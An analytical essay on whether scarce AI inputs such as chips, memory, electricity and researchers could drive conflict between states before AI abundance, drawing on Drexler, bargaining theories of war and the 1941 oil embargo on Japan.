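# Scarce chips, energy and talent as causes of conflict before AI abundance

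## Why AI abundance might reduce conflict, and why that help may come too late

To build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), companies need inputs that only a few suppliers control, including the fastest computer chips, the plants and machines that make them, refined minerals, large amounts of electricity, and researchers who know how to train the systems. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, now treat access to these inputs as a matter of national security.

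Some writers on AI expect it to lead to abundance, a rise in output so large that every major state could be far better off than now. They argue that states this rich would have little reason to fight over resources. But reaching abundance requires chips, energy and talent, which are scarce today. The scarcity period is the years when AI is already strategically valuable but these inputs are still scarce and abundance has not arrived. Even if wealth would keep the peace later, the prospect of it might not do so during those years.

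### Drexler's argument

Eric Drexler, an American engineer who popularized the idea of nanotechnology in the 1980s, has argued at length that AI abundance might reduce conflict. He presented the argument in a 2018 talk in London and returned to it in an essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024).

Drexler starts with two parties that hold equal shares of a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only if the other loses. If the total grows by 50 percent, both can gain, but if one takes 90 percent of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, even a party that gets only a tenth of it is 200 times richer than before, and a party that tries to take nine tenths risks a fight in which it could lose nearly everything. Drexler concludes that each does best to aim for a division that the other will see as reasonably fair. His word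 "Paretotopian" comes from "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

The argument uses logarithmic utility, the assumption that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner, rich or poor. Suppose two states hold 1 unit each and AI will raise the total from 2 units to 2,000. An equal split gives each state 1,000 units and raises its utility by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A state that takes 90 percent gets 1,800 units, which raises its utility by a further ln 1.8, or about 0.59, so nearly all of the benefit comes from taking part in the expansion.

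But taking 90 percent of today's 2 units also adds about 0.59, so on this measure the temptation to grab is exactly as strong in the poor world as in the rich one. Drexler concedes the point about logarithms in a footnote, but replies that most people would care much more about doubling their present income than about doubling a life-changing windfall. He may well be right, but the argument doesn't depend on this, because a grab also puts more at risk in the rich world. Suppose a failed grab leaves a state with half a unit in either world. Today, when restraint brings no gain, a state that cares only about expected utility should try the grab if its chance of success is better than 54 percent. With 2,000 units in prospect, it would need a chance of about 93 percent.

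Drexler says this holds only if leaders face what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion. If thousandfold growth comes as ten doublings and leaders look only one doubling ahead, the shared gain at each step is ln 2, or about 0.69, hardly more than the 0.59 from a grab. A grab whose failure forfeits only that step's growth is again worth trying at a 54 percent chance of success. The calming effect therefore depends on leaders considering the entire expansion at once, and governments do not usually plan that way.

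He also grants that wealth doesn't remove some motives, including the wish for power over others. On security, he says defense can be made stable even between unequal parties, but he mostly asserts this rather than showing it. In a later essay, *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he says his figures may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary or reclaiming sacred national soil. This exception matters because Taiwan, which China claims, makes most of the chips. Growth may also create new things to fight over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what could follow if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years, includes races to grab resources in space among the challenges.

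### What leaders believe before the wealth arrives

Drexler's essay includes the important condition that leaders must have "understood in advance" what AI will make possible. A future gain restrains a leader today only as far as the leader believes in it and does not discount it too heavily for being in the future.

Both can go into the example. Let *q* be the probability that the leader gives to abundance arriving and the state sharing in it. Let *d* be the weight the leader puts on gains that far off, compared with gains now, and *f* the fraction of the chance *q* that a grab today would forfeit. Against a grab that is sure to bring 0.59 now, the future holds the leader back only if

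*f* × *q* × *d* × 6.9 > 0.59,

which means that the product of *f*, *q* and *d* must exceed about 0.085. A patient leader who is certain of abundance, and who expects a grab to forfeit all of it, clears that bar easily. Now take a leader who gives abundance a 30 percent chance, counts gains ten years away at half weight, and thinks a grab would halve the chance of sharing in them. The product is 0.075, and the grab wins. These numbers are illustrations, and a real seizure has costs that the sum leaves out. Still, a leader can fall below the bar without being reckless or especially gloomy about AI.

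In 2018 Drexler himself thought that *q* was close to zero in official circles. He said there was no overlap between the technologies policymakers found credible and those that physics and engineering made realistic. He proposed that people outside government draft agreements early, so that officials would have them ready when "a hard shove from reality" discredited business as usual. After that, a fight over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd to everyone. But the shove would come when AI's effects were already obvious, and until then leaders would make decisions without the belief that is supposed to restrain them.

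Officials have since moved some way toward his view. The United States launched a partnership called Pax Silica to secure AI supply chains, and a US official quoted in Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) compared the role of compute (computing power) and minerals in this century to that of oil and steel in the last. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls AI a transformative force for the signatories' long-term prosperity. The signatories also undertake to reduce "excessive dependencies", to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". They may not act on the declaration, but it shows that they expect AI to bring wealth and plan to choose who gets access to the technology.

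For a state outside such a circle, believing in abundance could make conflict more likely. If it expects to share the expansion, it can gain at most 0.59 by grabbing, but if it expects its rival to keep the expansion, it stands to lose the whole 6.9, more than ten times as much. In that case, the more firmly it believes in abundance, the more reason it has to secure the inputs now.

*Coercive Cooperation* has a similar structure. Drexler gives each side 95 points for cooperation, 100 for winning a contest for domination and −100 for losing it. With those payoffs, a bid for domination beats cooperation only for a state that is more than 97.5 percent sure of winning. Drexler argues that states still don't cooperate because they don't regard the cooperative outcome as feasible. Their military and political institutions aim at winning, and each side fears that the other would exploit a concession.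 Leaders who have ruled out cooperation see only a choice between racing and submitting. Drexler regards these obstacles as part of the transition, and they would be most severe while chips, energy and talent are still scarce.

### From minerals to a trained model

The inputs form a chain, so a shortage at one stage delays the later ones. The chain begins with minerals, which refiners purify for use in chips, cables and data-center equipment. China dominates this refining. In *America needs partners to challenge China's critical mineral chokehold*, Fernandez (2026), a former US under-secretary of state, calls for allies to help reduce dependence on China.

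Engineers then design a chip with specialized software, and a chip factory, or fab, uses light to print the design onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML builds them, and each costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy. Leading-edge chips are those made with the most advanced process in volume use at the time. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its share of all contract chipmaking, including older kinds of chip, was lower, at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to market-research figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

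A fast processor is of little use for AI without memory that can keep it supplied with data. Three companies make this high-bandwidth memory, and their market shares can shift quickly. Samsung's rose from 21 to 33 percent in a single quarter of 2026 (박 [Park], *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, 2026). Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one AI accelerator. TSMC's method sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which makes the connections short and dense enough to keep the processor supplied. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, describes these steps more fully in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The finished accelerator ships roughly 16 weeks after the processor leaves the fab.

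Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centers, where developers train a model and then run it for users. Training means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the system predicts its training data well. Both training and running the model use electricity around the clock. Researchers decide what to train and how, and unlike the other inputs, they can resign and move abroad. China and the United States have the most top researchers, according to a count by The Economist reported secondhand in the bank MUFG's newsletter, *The AI Weekly* (2026).

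| Stage | Who dominates | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral refining | China | Leading refiner of 19 of the 20 most important industrial minerals | Fernandez |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Sole supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines | MacroPolo |
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys (US) | Main suppliers | MacroPolo |
| Leading-edge fabs | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90 percent of output | Epoch AI |
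| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50, 33 and 18 percent of revenue, mid-2026 (rounded) | 박 (Park) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Packages the leading AI chips | Epoch AI |
| Data centers | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (US) | 71 percent of AI compute, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Electricity | No single supplier | US data centers use the most | Stanford HAI |
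| Researchers | China, United States | Most top AI researchers | MUFG |

One company can dominate the supply of a component without that component being scarce. TSMC has a near-monopoly on leading-edge fabrication, yet the four largest designers of AI chips, all American, took only about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor output in 2025, compared with over 90 percent of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, by Epoch AI's estimate. An AI company short of processors could outbid a phone maker for them, but one short of memory had to wait for suppliers to build more capacity.

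The main bottleneck in chip production also shifts. Packaging held up production in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory did, and Epoch AI expects leading-edge fabs to become a more serious constraint over the next few years. Memory is scarce enough that customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines. In the third quarter of 2026, world revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4 percent from the previous quarter. Buyers were competing to secure supply rather than negotiating over price, a Counterpoint analyst explained in ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026), and the main new memory fabs will not start production until 2028. This evidence suggests that the scarcity period has begun and, for memory at least, will last for some years.

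Companies can settle a shortage among themselves by price, but it becomes a dispute between states when it occurs at a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that one state can cut others off. Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including China's own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Pax Silica covers the chain from minerals to compute as one system, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to two of the tightest chokepoints, take part without having signed, according to Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*.

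### Three levels of conflict

States already contend over this chain, using means that vary greatly in severity. One is economic coercion, in which a state uses its control over trade, finance or licenses to weaken another state or change its conduct. For chips, this usually means export controls, which forbid sales abroad or require a government license for them. According to Epoch AI, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American controls effectively closed that market. Smuggling is at the same level of severity, because it evades trade rules without attacking anyone.

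Espionage and sabotage are covert. A spy copies a chip design or a trained model's files without depriving the owner of them, whereas a saboteur disables a plant or a power line, physically or through its computers. The government responsible will usually deny either act, so the victim may be unsure whom to punish.

Armed force means open military action: bombing, invasion, or a blockade. A blockade stops trade, as an embargo does, but warships enforce it and may fire on ships that ignore it.

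A war can damage the AI supply chain even if the supply chain did not cause the war. During the 2026 war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction, but this is not evidence that anyone fought over chips. A long record of export controls also does not prove that states would go to war over the same goods. Coercion can replace force, because a state that can cut off its rival's supply of chips has less need to bomb the rival's fabs. It can also lead to force if the rival comes to believe it has no other way to get chips.

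## When a scarce input gives a state reason to fight

A state that cannot buy enough of an input can pay more, make do with less, look for another supplier, give in to the supplier's demands, or fight. Fighting usually destroys more lives and wealth than the other options, so a shortage alone does not explain a war. A full explanation must also include why the two sides failed to reach a deal that would have spared them both those losses.

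### Why a deal usually beats a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon made this question the starting point for much of the later theory of war. He imagines two players who can agree on a split of $100 or fight for all of it. Fighting costs each player $20 and each has an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Many splits would give each player more than $30, and both would prefer any of these to fighting.

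The result holds far beyond this example. Let *p* be the chance that state A wins, and measure each side's cost of war as a fraction of what is at stake. A will accept any share larger than *p* minus its own cost, and B will concede any share smaller than *p* plus its own cost. The range of shares acceptable to both is as wide as the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever war costs either side anything.

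Scarcity matters because it raises the stakes. If the $100 becomes $1,000 and fighting still costs $20, a fight is worth $480 to each side. The acceptable splits run from $480 to $520, a range that covers 4 percent of the total instead of 40 percent. A deal is still possible, but the two sides have less room for error in finding it.

Leaders can miss that deal if each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If both players in the $100 example feel certain of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split will satisfy both. Talking may not help, because each side has a reason to exaggerate. Before their war with Russia in 1904, Japan's leaders could not just tell the Russians how good their forces were. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. A state under embargo likewise has reason to overstate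 how long its stocks of a scarce input will last.

Two states can share a chip plant by dividing its output, even though the plant itself cannot be split. For a prize that is truly indivisible, Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the states could draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them and avoid the losses of fighting. However, the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

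### Deals that neither side can trust

No court or police force can hold a state to its word, so two states may fight even when there is a deal they both prefer to war, because at least one of them would have reason to break it later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It can cause a war even between leaders who agree about who is stronger.

The best-known case is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still has a good chance of winning. Its motive can be the peacetime terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear invasion. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait in 1990–91. If Iraq had dominated the supply of oil, it would have had leverage over the United States, whose economy relied on oil, even though it was never going to invade.

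Robert Powell, another political scientist, worked out how big the shift in power has to be. Suppose the rising state would win a war today with probability *p* and next year with probability *p* + Δ, and that fighting destroys a fraction *k* of everything at stake. If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*) of the total in each later year. If it waits, it will have to give its rival whatever the rival could then win by force, which leaves 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *k*). For leaders patient enough that one more good year hardly matters, fighting now is better when

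Δ(1 − *k*) > *k*.

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, for instance, a declining state has reason to fight only if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. That is a very large change to expect in a short time. Slower shifts leave room for a deal, because the declining state loses less by waiting than by fighting.

A related problem arises when the thing under negotiation is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad. One of its main reasons, according to Fearon, was that it expected him to use them to press for more. Chips and electricity raise the same problem to the extent that AI adds to military strength. The seller then worries about what the buyer will do with the chips, and the buyer worries about being cut off once it depends on the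 seller. Either fear can prevent a trade that would benefit both.

A scarce input is less likely to cause war if it changes hands gradually. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that if each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting the terms and need never fight. War becomes a danger when a concession makes the balance jump. In Powell's version of the model, if war destroys a fifth of the value, the jump again has to be at least 25 points to make war certain. A stronger state can also avoid a preventive attack by giving up some of its new strength. European powers once did this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let the others gain some too. A government with a lead in AI could in principle do the same by sharing access to chips, if it were willing to narrow its lead.

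### What the buyer expects

Snyder (2016), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, sets out the two traditional views on whether trade between states prevents war or causes it. Liberals argue that trade makes war more costly because fighting interrupts it. Realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for security, answer that dependence on trade is a weakness, and that a state may try to escape it by seizing the resources it needs.

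Copeland (2015), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, tries to settle the dispute with trade expectations theory. The theory holds that dependence gives leaders a reason to keep the peace if they expect trade to continue on good terms, but a reason to fight before their state weakens if they expect to be cut off. Present trade can therefore be a poor guide to the risk of war, since a state may buy freely today and still expect an embargo next year.

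The theory is hard to apply in case studies because expectations are hard to observe. A historian who knows that a state went to war may infer from the war itself that its leaders were pessimistic about trade. The best protection against this error is to look for signs of what leaders expected before they acted, such as stockpiling, internal forecasts or the terms of export licenses. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that work of this kind does not trace expectations to objective features of the international system. Gartzke finds Copeland's evidence impressive but criticizes ambiguities in both the theory and the method.

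*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) helps explain why a buyer might come to expect to be cut off. Farrell and Newman observe that economic networks tend to grow unevenly, so that a few hubs handle much of the traffic. A government with authority over a hub can use it to gather information about others or to shut them out. They call the second use the chokepoint effect. One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send payment instructions. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

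To use a chokepoint, a government needs a hub on its territory and laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub. Chips and payments differ on both counts. Cutting off access also works more slowly for chips. A bank that loses access to SWIFT can't send messages through it the next day, but a company that loses access to new chips still has its old ones and some time to adapt. Other buyers who see this may start looking for alternatives before they are cut off themselves, so a government that uses a chokepoint often may weaken it.

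### An example with invented numbers

A simple example with invented numbers shows how these ideas fit together. In it, *q* and *d* have different meanings than in the discussion of abundance.

Suppose a state gets 100 units of value a year if it can buy a scarce input and 40 if it can't. If it went to war to take the source, it would get the full 100 with probability 0.6 and nothing if it lost. War would destroy 10 units either way, so the expected value of war is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50.

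Let *q* be the chance, as the state's leaders see it, that supply will continue. Peace is then worth 100*q* + 40(1 − *q*), or 40 + 60*q*. War is the better choice only if this is less than 50, so *q* must be below 1/6. Leaders who see a one-in-five chance of continued supply do better to stay at peace.

The threshold also shows how little supply a peace deal might need to guarantee. If value rises in proportion to deliveries, a guarantee of one sixth of normal supply leaves the buyer as well off as a war would. In most cases the supplier could easily provide that much. But the buyer has to believe the guarantee, and may not if it has just been cut off.

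Greater dependence makes the buyer's expectations matter more. If the state still got 80 without the input, it would never fight, since even a complete cut-off would leave it better off than war. If it got only 10, war would leave it better off whenever *q* was below about 0.44. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, reasoned similarly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when he said that the United States would use force over oil only in a case of "actual strangulation of the industrialized world".

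The example so far assumes that the victor captures the input undamaged. Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues (2012), in *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars*, use a more general assumption. In their model, one country owns a resource and another can either buy it or invade. An invader captures a fraction of the remaining stock, and the war destroys the rest. If the victor in the example captures a fraction *w* of the input, victory yields 40 + 60*w* and war is worth 14 + 36*w*. If the fighting destroys the input completely, war is worth 14, which is less than the 40 that a state still has in peace when it is cut off entirely. Even a state that has been cut off should fight only if it expects to capture more than about 72 percent of the input in working order.

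The economists mainly studied how the temptation to invade changes over time. They found that it depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much buyers cut back when the price rises. If the elasticity is one half, halving the supply quadruples the price, so the smaller supply is worth twice as much in total. Demand for oil is even less elastic in the short run. As the stock runs down, what remains becomes more valuable, and so does an invasion. Competing oil companies make this worse because none of them considers how its own pumping affects the risk of war. Once they expect an invasion, they pump faster, which makes it happen sooner.

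A government that controls its country's sales can sometimes prevent the war by slowing extraction, but it can also cause one. Because the government cannot bind itself to a long-term contract, the buyer has to stay armed every year to get good terms, and if arming costs enough, the buyer does better by going to war. Governments that license chip exports should take both possibilities seriously, but the comparison with oil is limited. A fab makes new chips every year, and companies can build more fabs, so a shortage may ease with time. Also, the seller in the model wants only a good price for its resource, whereas a government that restricts chips often wants to keep a rival weak, and a buyer can't change that by offering more money.

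#### When the aim is to destroy the input

An attacker that can't capture an input may still want to deny it to a rival. Suppose the fighting destroys the input whoever wins, and the attacker values the resulting harm to its rival at *d*. War is now worth 14 + *d*, and it pays when

*d* > 26 + 60*q*.

A state that is sure of its own supply would gain from attacking the supplier's plants only if it valued the harm at more than 86, because it would be destroying something it uses. For a state that has been cut off entirely, the threshold falls to 26. A complete embargo therefore removes one of the buyer's reasons not to attack the plants.

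Denial doesn't require a full war, either. A sabotage operation or a few missiles might also cost 10 but carry no risk of losing everything. The attacker would then keep its 40, and the strike would be worthwhile when *d* exceeded 10 + 60*q*. This relies on the strong assumption that the victim doesn't hit back, but it suggests that attacks to damage an input should be more common than wars to capture one.

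#### When the buyer can wait or hit back

Now suppose that supply has stopped completely, but the state can build or find a substitute that restores the full 100 after *n* years. Over ten years, peace yields 40*n* + 100(10 − *n*), or 1,000 − 60*n*. If the war does lasting damage, so that the loss of 10 recurs every year as in Powell's model, the original war is worth 500 over the ten years. Seizure is then better than peace only if *n* is greater than about 8.3. If the state loses the 10 only once, war is worth 590 and the threshold falls to about 6.8 years.

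Both figures are long because even a slow substitute delivers the full 100 for certain once it arrives, while war puts everything at risk. A state that expects its own industry to catch up in five years would get 700 by waiting. Impatience lowers the first threshold only modestly. If leaders count each year as worth nine tenths of the one before, it drops from 8.3 years to 7.4.

The buyer may also have a chokepoint. Suppose it can cut off something the supplier needs, losing 5 itself, and that this restores its supply with probability *r*. Retaliation is then worth 35 + 60*r*, which is more than war is worth if *r* is above one in four. If the supplier expects retaliation, the threat alone may keep supply flowing. But retaliation doesn't always reduce the risk of war. The supplier now has a shortage too and has learned that its own imports are unsafe, so it may also consider using force.

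### The skeptics' case

Some scholars doubt that states fight much over resources. In *The Oil Wars Myth*, Meierding examines a century of violence between states and concludes that countries do not launch major wars to get oil and have at most engaged in "mild sparring" over it. An invader has to defeat the defending army and occupy the territory, other countries may retaliate, and the oil companies whose help it needs may refuse to work with it. In *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, Meierding (2020) applies this argument to the South China Sea, where Chinese ships had repeatedly harassed Vietnamese and Malaysian drilling. She expected the sparring to continue without leading to a larger war.

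The cost of war has a large effect on the worked example. If war costs 20 instead of 10, fighting would leave the state with 40, the same as a complete cut-off. Above 20, no embargo would make a war of seizure worthwhile, and a hostile population could easily add that much to the cost of an occupation.

Part of the disagreement is about how to classify wars. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an older study that found significant economic causes in 14 of the 20 major wars between 1878 and 1918. They also count the Chaco War of the 1930s, in which Paraguay and Bolivia fought over land wrongly believed to be rich in oil. Meierding classifies that war as a "red herring". A resource can be one cause of a war without being the main one, so a long list of wars with economic causes doesn't refute her.

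The War of the Pacific, which began in 1879, before the age of oil, is a stronger counterexample. Chile fought Bolivia and Peru for control of valuable guano deposits, and its victory increased its treasury by 900 percent. Meierding accepts that states may once have been more willing to fight over resources. In her concluding chapter, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, she argues that oil became worth fighting over only around 1912. By then nationalism had made foreign populations harder to rule, and other states were becoming less tolerant of conquest.

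Anyone who tried to seize a chip plant would face the same obstacles, and the plant is easier to break than an oil field. Meierding's argument seems convincing about seizure, but it applies much less to attacks meant to deny others the plant's output, because a state that only wants to destroy a plant does not have to occupy the surrounding land or win over the engineers.

A separate objection concerns preventive war. In the 1980s the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that states often don't use "windows of opportunity", the periods when they are temporarily stronger than a rival. Fearon cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that preventive motives rarely cause a war on their own. Powell describes how President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war", and that the United States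 might have to consider starting that war at the best moment. The United States never started one, although the Soviet nuclear force kept growing.

A state that waits can usually still fight later, and its situation may improve in the meantime, which is one reason to hold back. This is less true of a state whose strength depends on the input it has lost. Suppose a cut-off will reduce the state's chance of victory from 0.6 this year to 0.4 next year as its stocks run down. War next year would be worth 30, less than the 40 it can get by submitting, so its leaders have to decide now whether to fight or give up the option. Skeptics therefore have the most difficulty dismissing cases in which an embargo wears down the buyer's military strength.

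### Four questions for each case

The results above suggest four things to find out about any scarce input:

1. Can an attacker seize it in working order? If not, a war of seizure makes little sense, but an attack to destroy the input may still do so.
2. Does the buyer expect supply to continue? The best evidence is what its leaders said and did before the crisis, since their later explanations may be attempts to justify a decision.
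3. How long is the substitution time? What matters is the leaders' own estimate, and they may be too hopeful about their domestic industry or not hopeful enough.
4. Can the buyer retaliate? An economic response may restore supply without force, or it may give the other side a shortage of its own.

The answers matter in combination. A state that expects no further supply of an input but can replace it within three years has little reason to fight for it. A state that can neither capture nor replace the input may become more interested in denying it to others, especially if a rival depends on the same source.

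The example treats each state as one person who wants to maximize wealth and knows the odds. Real governments often differ, and even fairly modest differences change the answer a great deal. The table uses the original war of seizure, again with invented numbers.

| Change to the example | Value of war | War pays if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.17 |
| Leaders bear only a tenth of the war's cost | 59 | 0.32 |
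| Leaders value the captured territory itself at 30 | 68 | 0.47 |
| Leaders believe they have an 80 percent chance of winning | 70 | 0.50 |

Overconfidence has the largest effect. Leaders who overrate their army's chance of winning by 20 percentage points would fight even if they thought supply had a 45 percent chance of continuing. Ideology can have almost as large an effect. A government that regards a territory as part of the nation may want it whether or not it contains anything scarce, and the shortage may then affect only when it fights.

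Fearon notes that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Powell adds that a ruling faction may choose war because victory would improve its chances of staying in power, even when the country as a whole would do better with a settlement. Its rivals at home could promise to protect its interests if it kept the peace, but the faction would have no way to hold them to that promise after losing office.

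## The oil embargo on Japan in 1941

In the summer of 1941 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands stopped selling oil to Japan, which had been fighting in China for four years. In December Japan went to war with all three. This is the best-documented case of a great power losing a vital input and then going to war. Morton notes in *Japan's Decision for War*, a chapter of a US Army history, that the leading participants left first-hand accounts, and several of their forecasts of how long the oil would last survive.

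### Dependence on American oil

Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). No other seller could easily replace the United States, which produced 63 percent of the world's oil in 1940. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, produced only 3 percent, but that was enough to cover Japan's imports, and no other source of that size was within convenient reach.

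Japan had been trying to escape this dependence for years. In 1936 the government adopted an army program that called for a "firm position" in China and expansion into Southeast Asia to secure raw materials. The invasion of China in 1937 made the dependence worse because the war used so much fuel.

### From partial limits to a full embargo

The United States restricted trade with Japan in small steps. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would end the two countries' commercial treaty. A year later President Roosevelt banned sales of high-octane aviation gasoline, some lubricants, and certain grades of steel and scrap iron. The ban covered all scrap iron by September 1940, iron ore and steel by December, and copper by January 1941. Ordinary oil was still exempt because, as Roosevelt told his senior diplomats in October 1940, he believed a complete cut-off would drive Japan to attack the Dutch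 East Indies.

Japan tried to buy more oil from the Dutch, but the talks collapsed on 18 June 1941. Japan's Cabinet Planning Board admitted in *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) that the policy of building a "new order" in the region had hindered the negotiations. In late July Japanese troops occupied southern French Indochina, partly to frighten the Dutch into selling. Roosevelt had offered Japan guaranteed access to Indochina's raw materials if it left the territory neutral, but nothing came of the offer. On 26 July he froze Japanese assets in the United States.

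Roosevelt did not mean the freeze to stop all oil. A Japanese importer now needed an export license from the State Department and a permit from the Treasury to release the dollars for payment. Roosevelt planned to use these requirements as a noose that he could "jerk now and then". But the officials who handled the paperwork, led by Dean Acheson at the State Department, wanted tougher sanctions and turned down every request. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too. When Roosevelt returned from meeting Churchill in August, he found out that oil sales had stopped, and he let the decision stand. His reasons remain unclear, but Jeffrey Record suggests that he may have feared looking weak or may already have thought war was certain.

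The embargo has no agreed starting date because it consisted of refused permits. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar Japanese account, lists an embargo on aviation gasoline on 1 August and a general one on 17 August. According to the same account, Japan's government and high command put the chance of a break in economic relations at fifty-fifty or less, took the risk, and were surprised by the result.

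### How the navy's reserves set a deadline

Japan had stockpiled enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, but it would run out sooner in a major campaign. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the Naval General Staff, told the Emperor soon after the freeze that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. He doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. According to Morton, Nagano advised dropping the alliance with Germany and Italy and reaching an agreement with the United States.

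By 6 September, when Japan's leaders met in the Emperor's presence, Nagano's emphasis had changed. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (1941), he still asked for peace if Japan could get it, but he warned that oil stocks were shrinking every day and that American forces would be hard to resist by the second half of 1942. He admitted that Japan could neither conquer the United States nor break its will to fight. If war had to come, he concluded, Japan should start it soon and take resource-rich areas first. This is the reasoning of a preventive war, although the embargo itself was causing much of Japan's decline.

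Under the *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, Japan would decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October. General Tojo, the war minister, read this as a decision to fight, but Prince Konoye, the prime minister, apparently did not. On 24 September the army and navy chiefs demanded a final choice by 15 October. They cited fuel, the American buildup, the weather, and the need to finish the southern campaign by mid-March in case the Soviet Union attacked. Konoye asked for more time, failed to persuade Tojo, and resigned. Tojo replaced him on 18 October.

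The new cabinet reviewed the whole question, including the oil. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, another of the postwar Japanese accounts, gives the forecast that the Planning Board presented on 30 October. The forecast started from 8.4 million tons of oil stored in Japan and assumed that war would begin in early December.

| Tons of oil | First year | Second year | Third year |
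|---|---|---|---|
| Expected production, including captured fields | 850,000 | 2,600,000 | 5,300,000 |
| Stock left at the end of the year | 2,550,000 | 150,000 | 700,000 |

By these figures, Japan would use about 5 million tons in the second year, and the stock left at the end of that year would last 11 days. Even that reserve depended on the army capturing the southern oil fields within four or five months. The planners expected that if Japan waited until March to attack, it would run short of oil by the middle of the second year and be unable to go on fighting. They ruled out synthetic fuel because the industry could not yet make enough of it.

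In September, Teiichi Suzuki forecast in the *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941) that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942. Yet a stock of 8.4 million tons, used at 5 million a year, would last about 20 months. Suzuki may have counted only part of the stock, or he may have exaggerated, as he had been pressing for a decision since July. The embargo put Japan under time pressure, but officials who favored acting soon also influenced how short the time seemed.

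On 5 November Japan's leaders decided to start the war in early December unless negotiations succeeded. They confirmed the decision on 1 December and attacked on 7 December, Hawaiian time.

### Taking the oil and getting it home

The Dutch East Indies were a far easier target than the United States. Germany had occupied the Netherlands in 1940, and Britain could spare few ships for Asia. Japan committed only 11 of its 51 army divisions to the southern campaign. Its army chief expected to take the Philippines in 53 days, Malaya in 100 and the Indies in 150. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report*, Japan virtually eliminated Allied air power in all three at the start. Java fell in March 1942.

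The Dutch East Indies were weakly defended, but oil shipped from there to Japan would have to pass American bases in the Philippines and British bases in Malaya. Some army planners wanted to leave the Philippines alone at first, hoping to delay American entry into the war. The navy objected that American ships and aircraft there could then cut the supply line. The two services agreed to attack the Philippines and Malaya together, which meant war with the United States, the world's largest industrial power. The navy later added the raid on Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

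The oil fields themselves recovered well. The Dutch had wrecked many wells and refineries, but the oil was still in the ground, and Japanese crews could repair the equipment or drill again. A damaged fab would be much harder to restore. Allied experts had little firm intelligence, but they estimated during the war that Japan obtained about 11 million barrels of crude (roughly 1.5 million tons) from the Indies in 1942. They expected 55 million barrels to be available in 1943. Both figures exceed the Planning Board's forecast for all of Japan's production.

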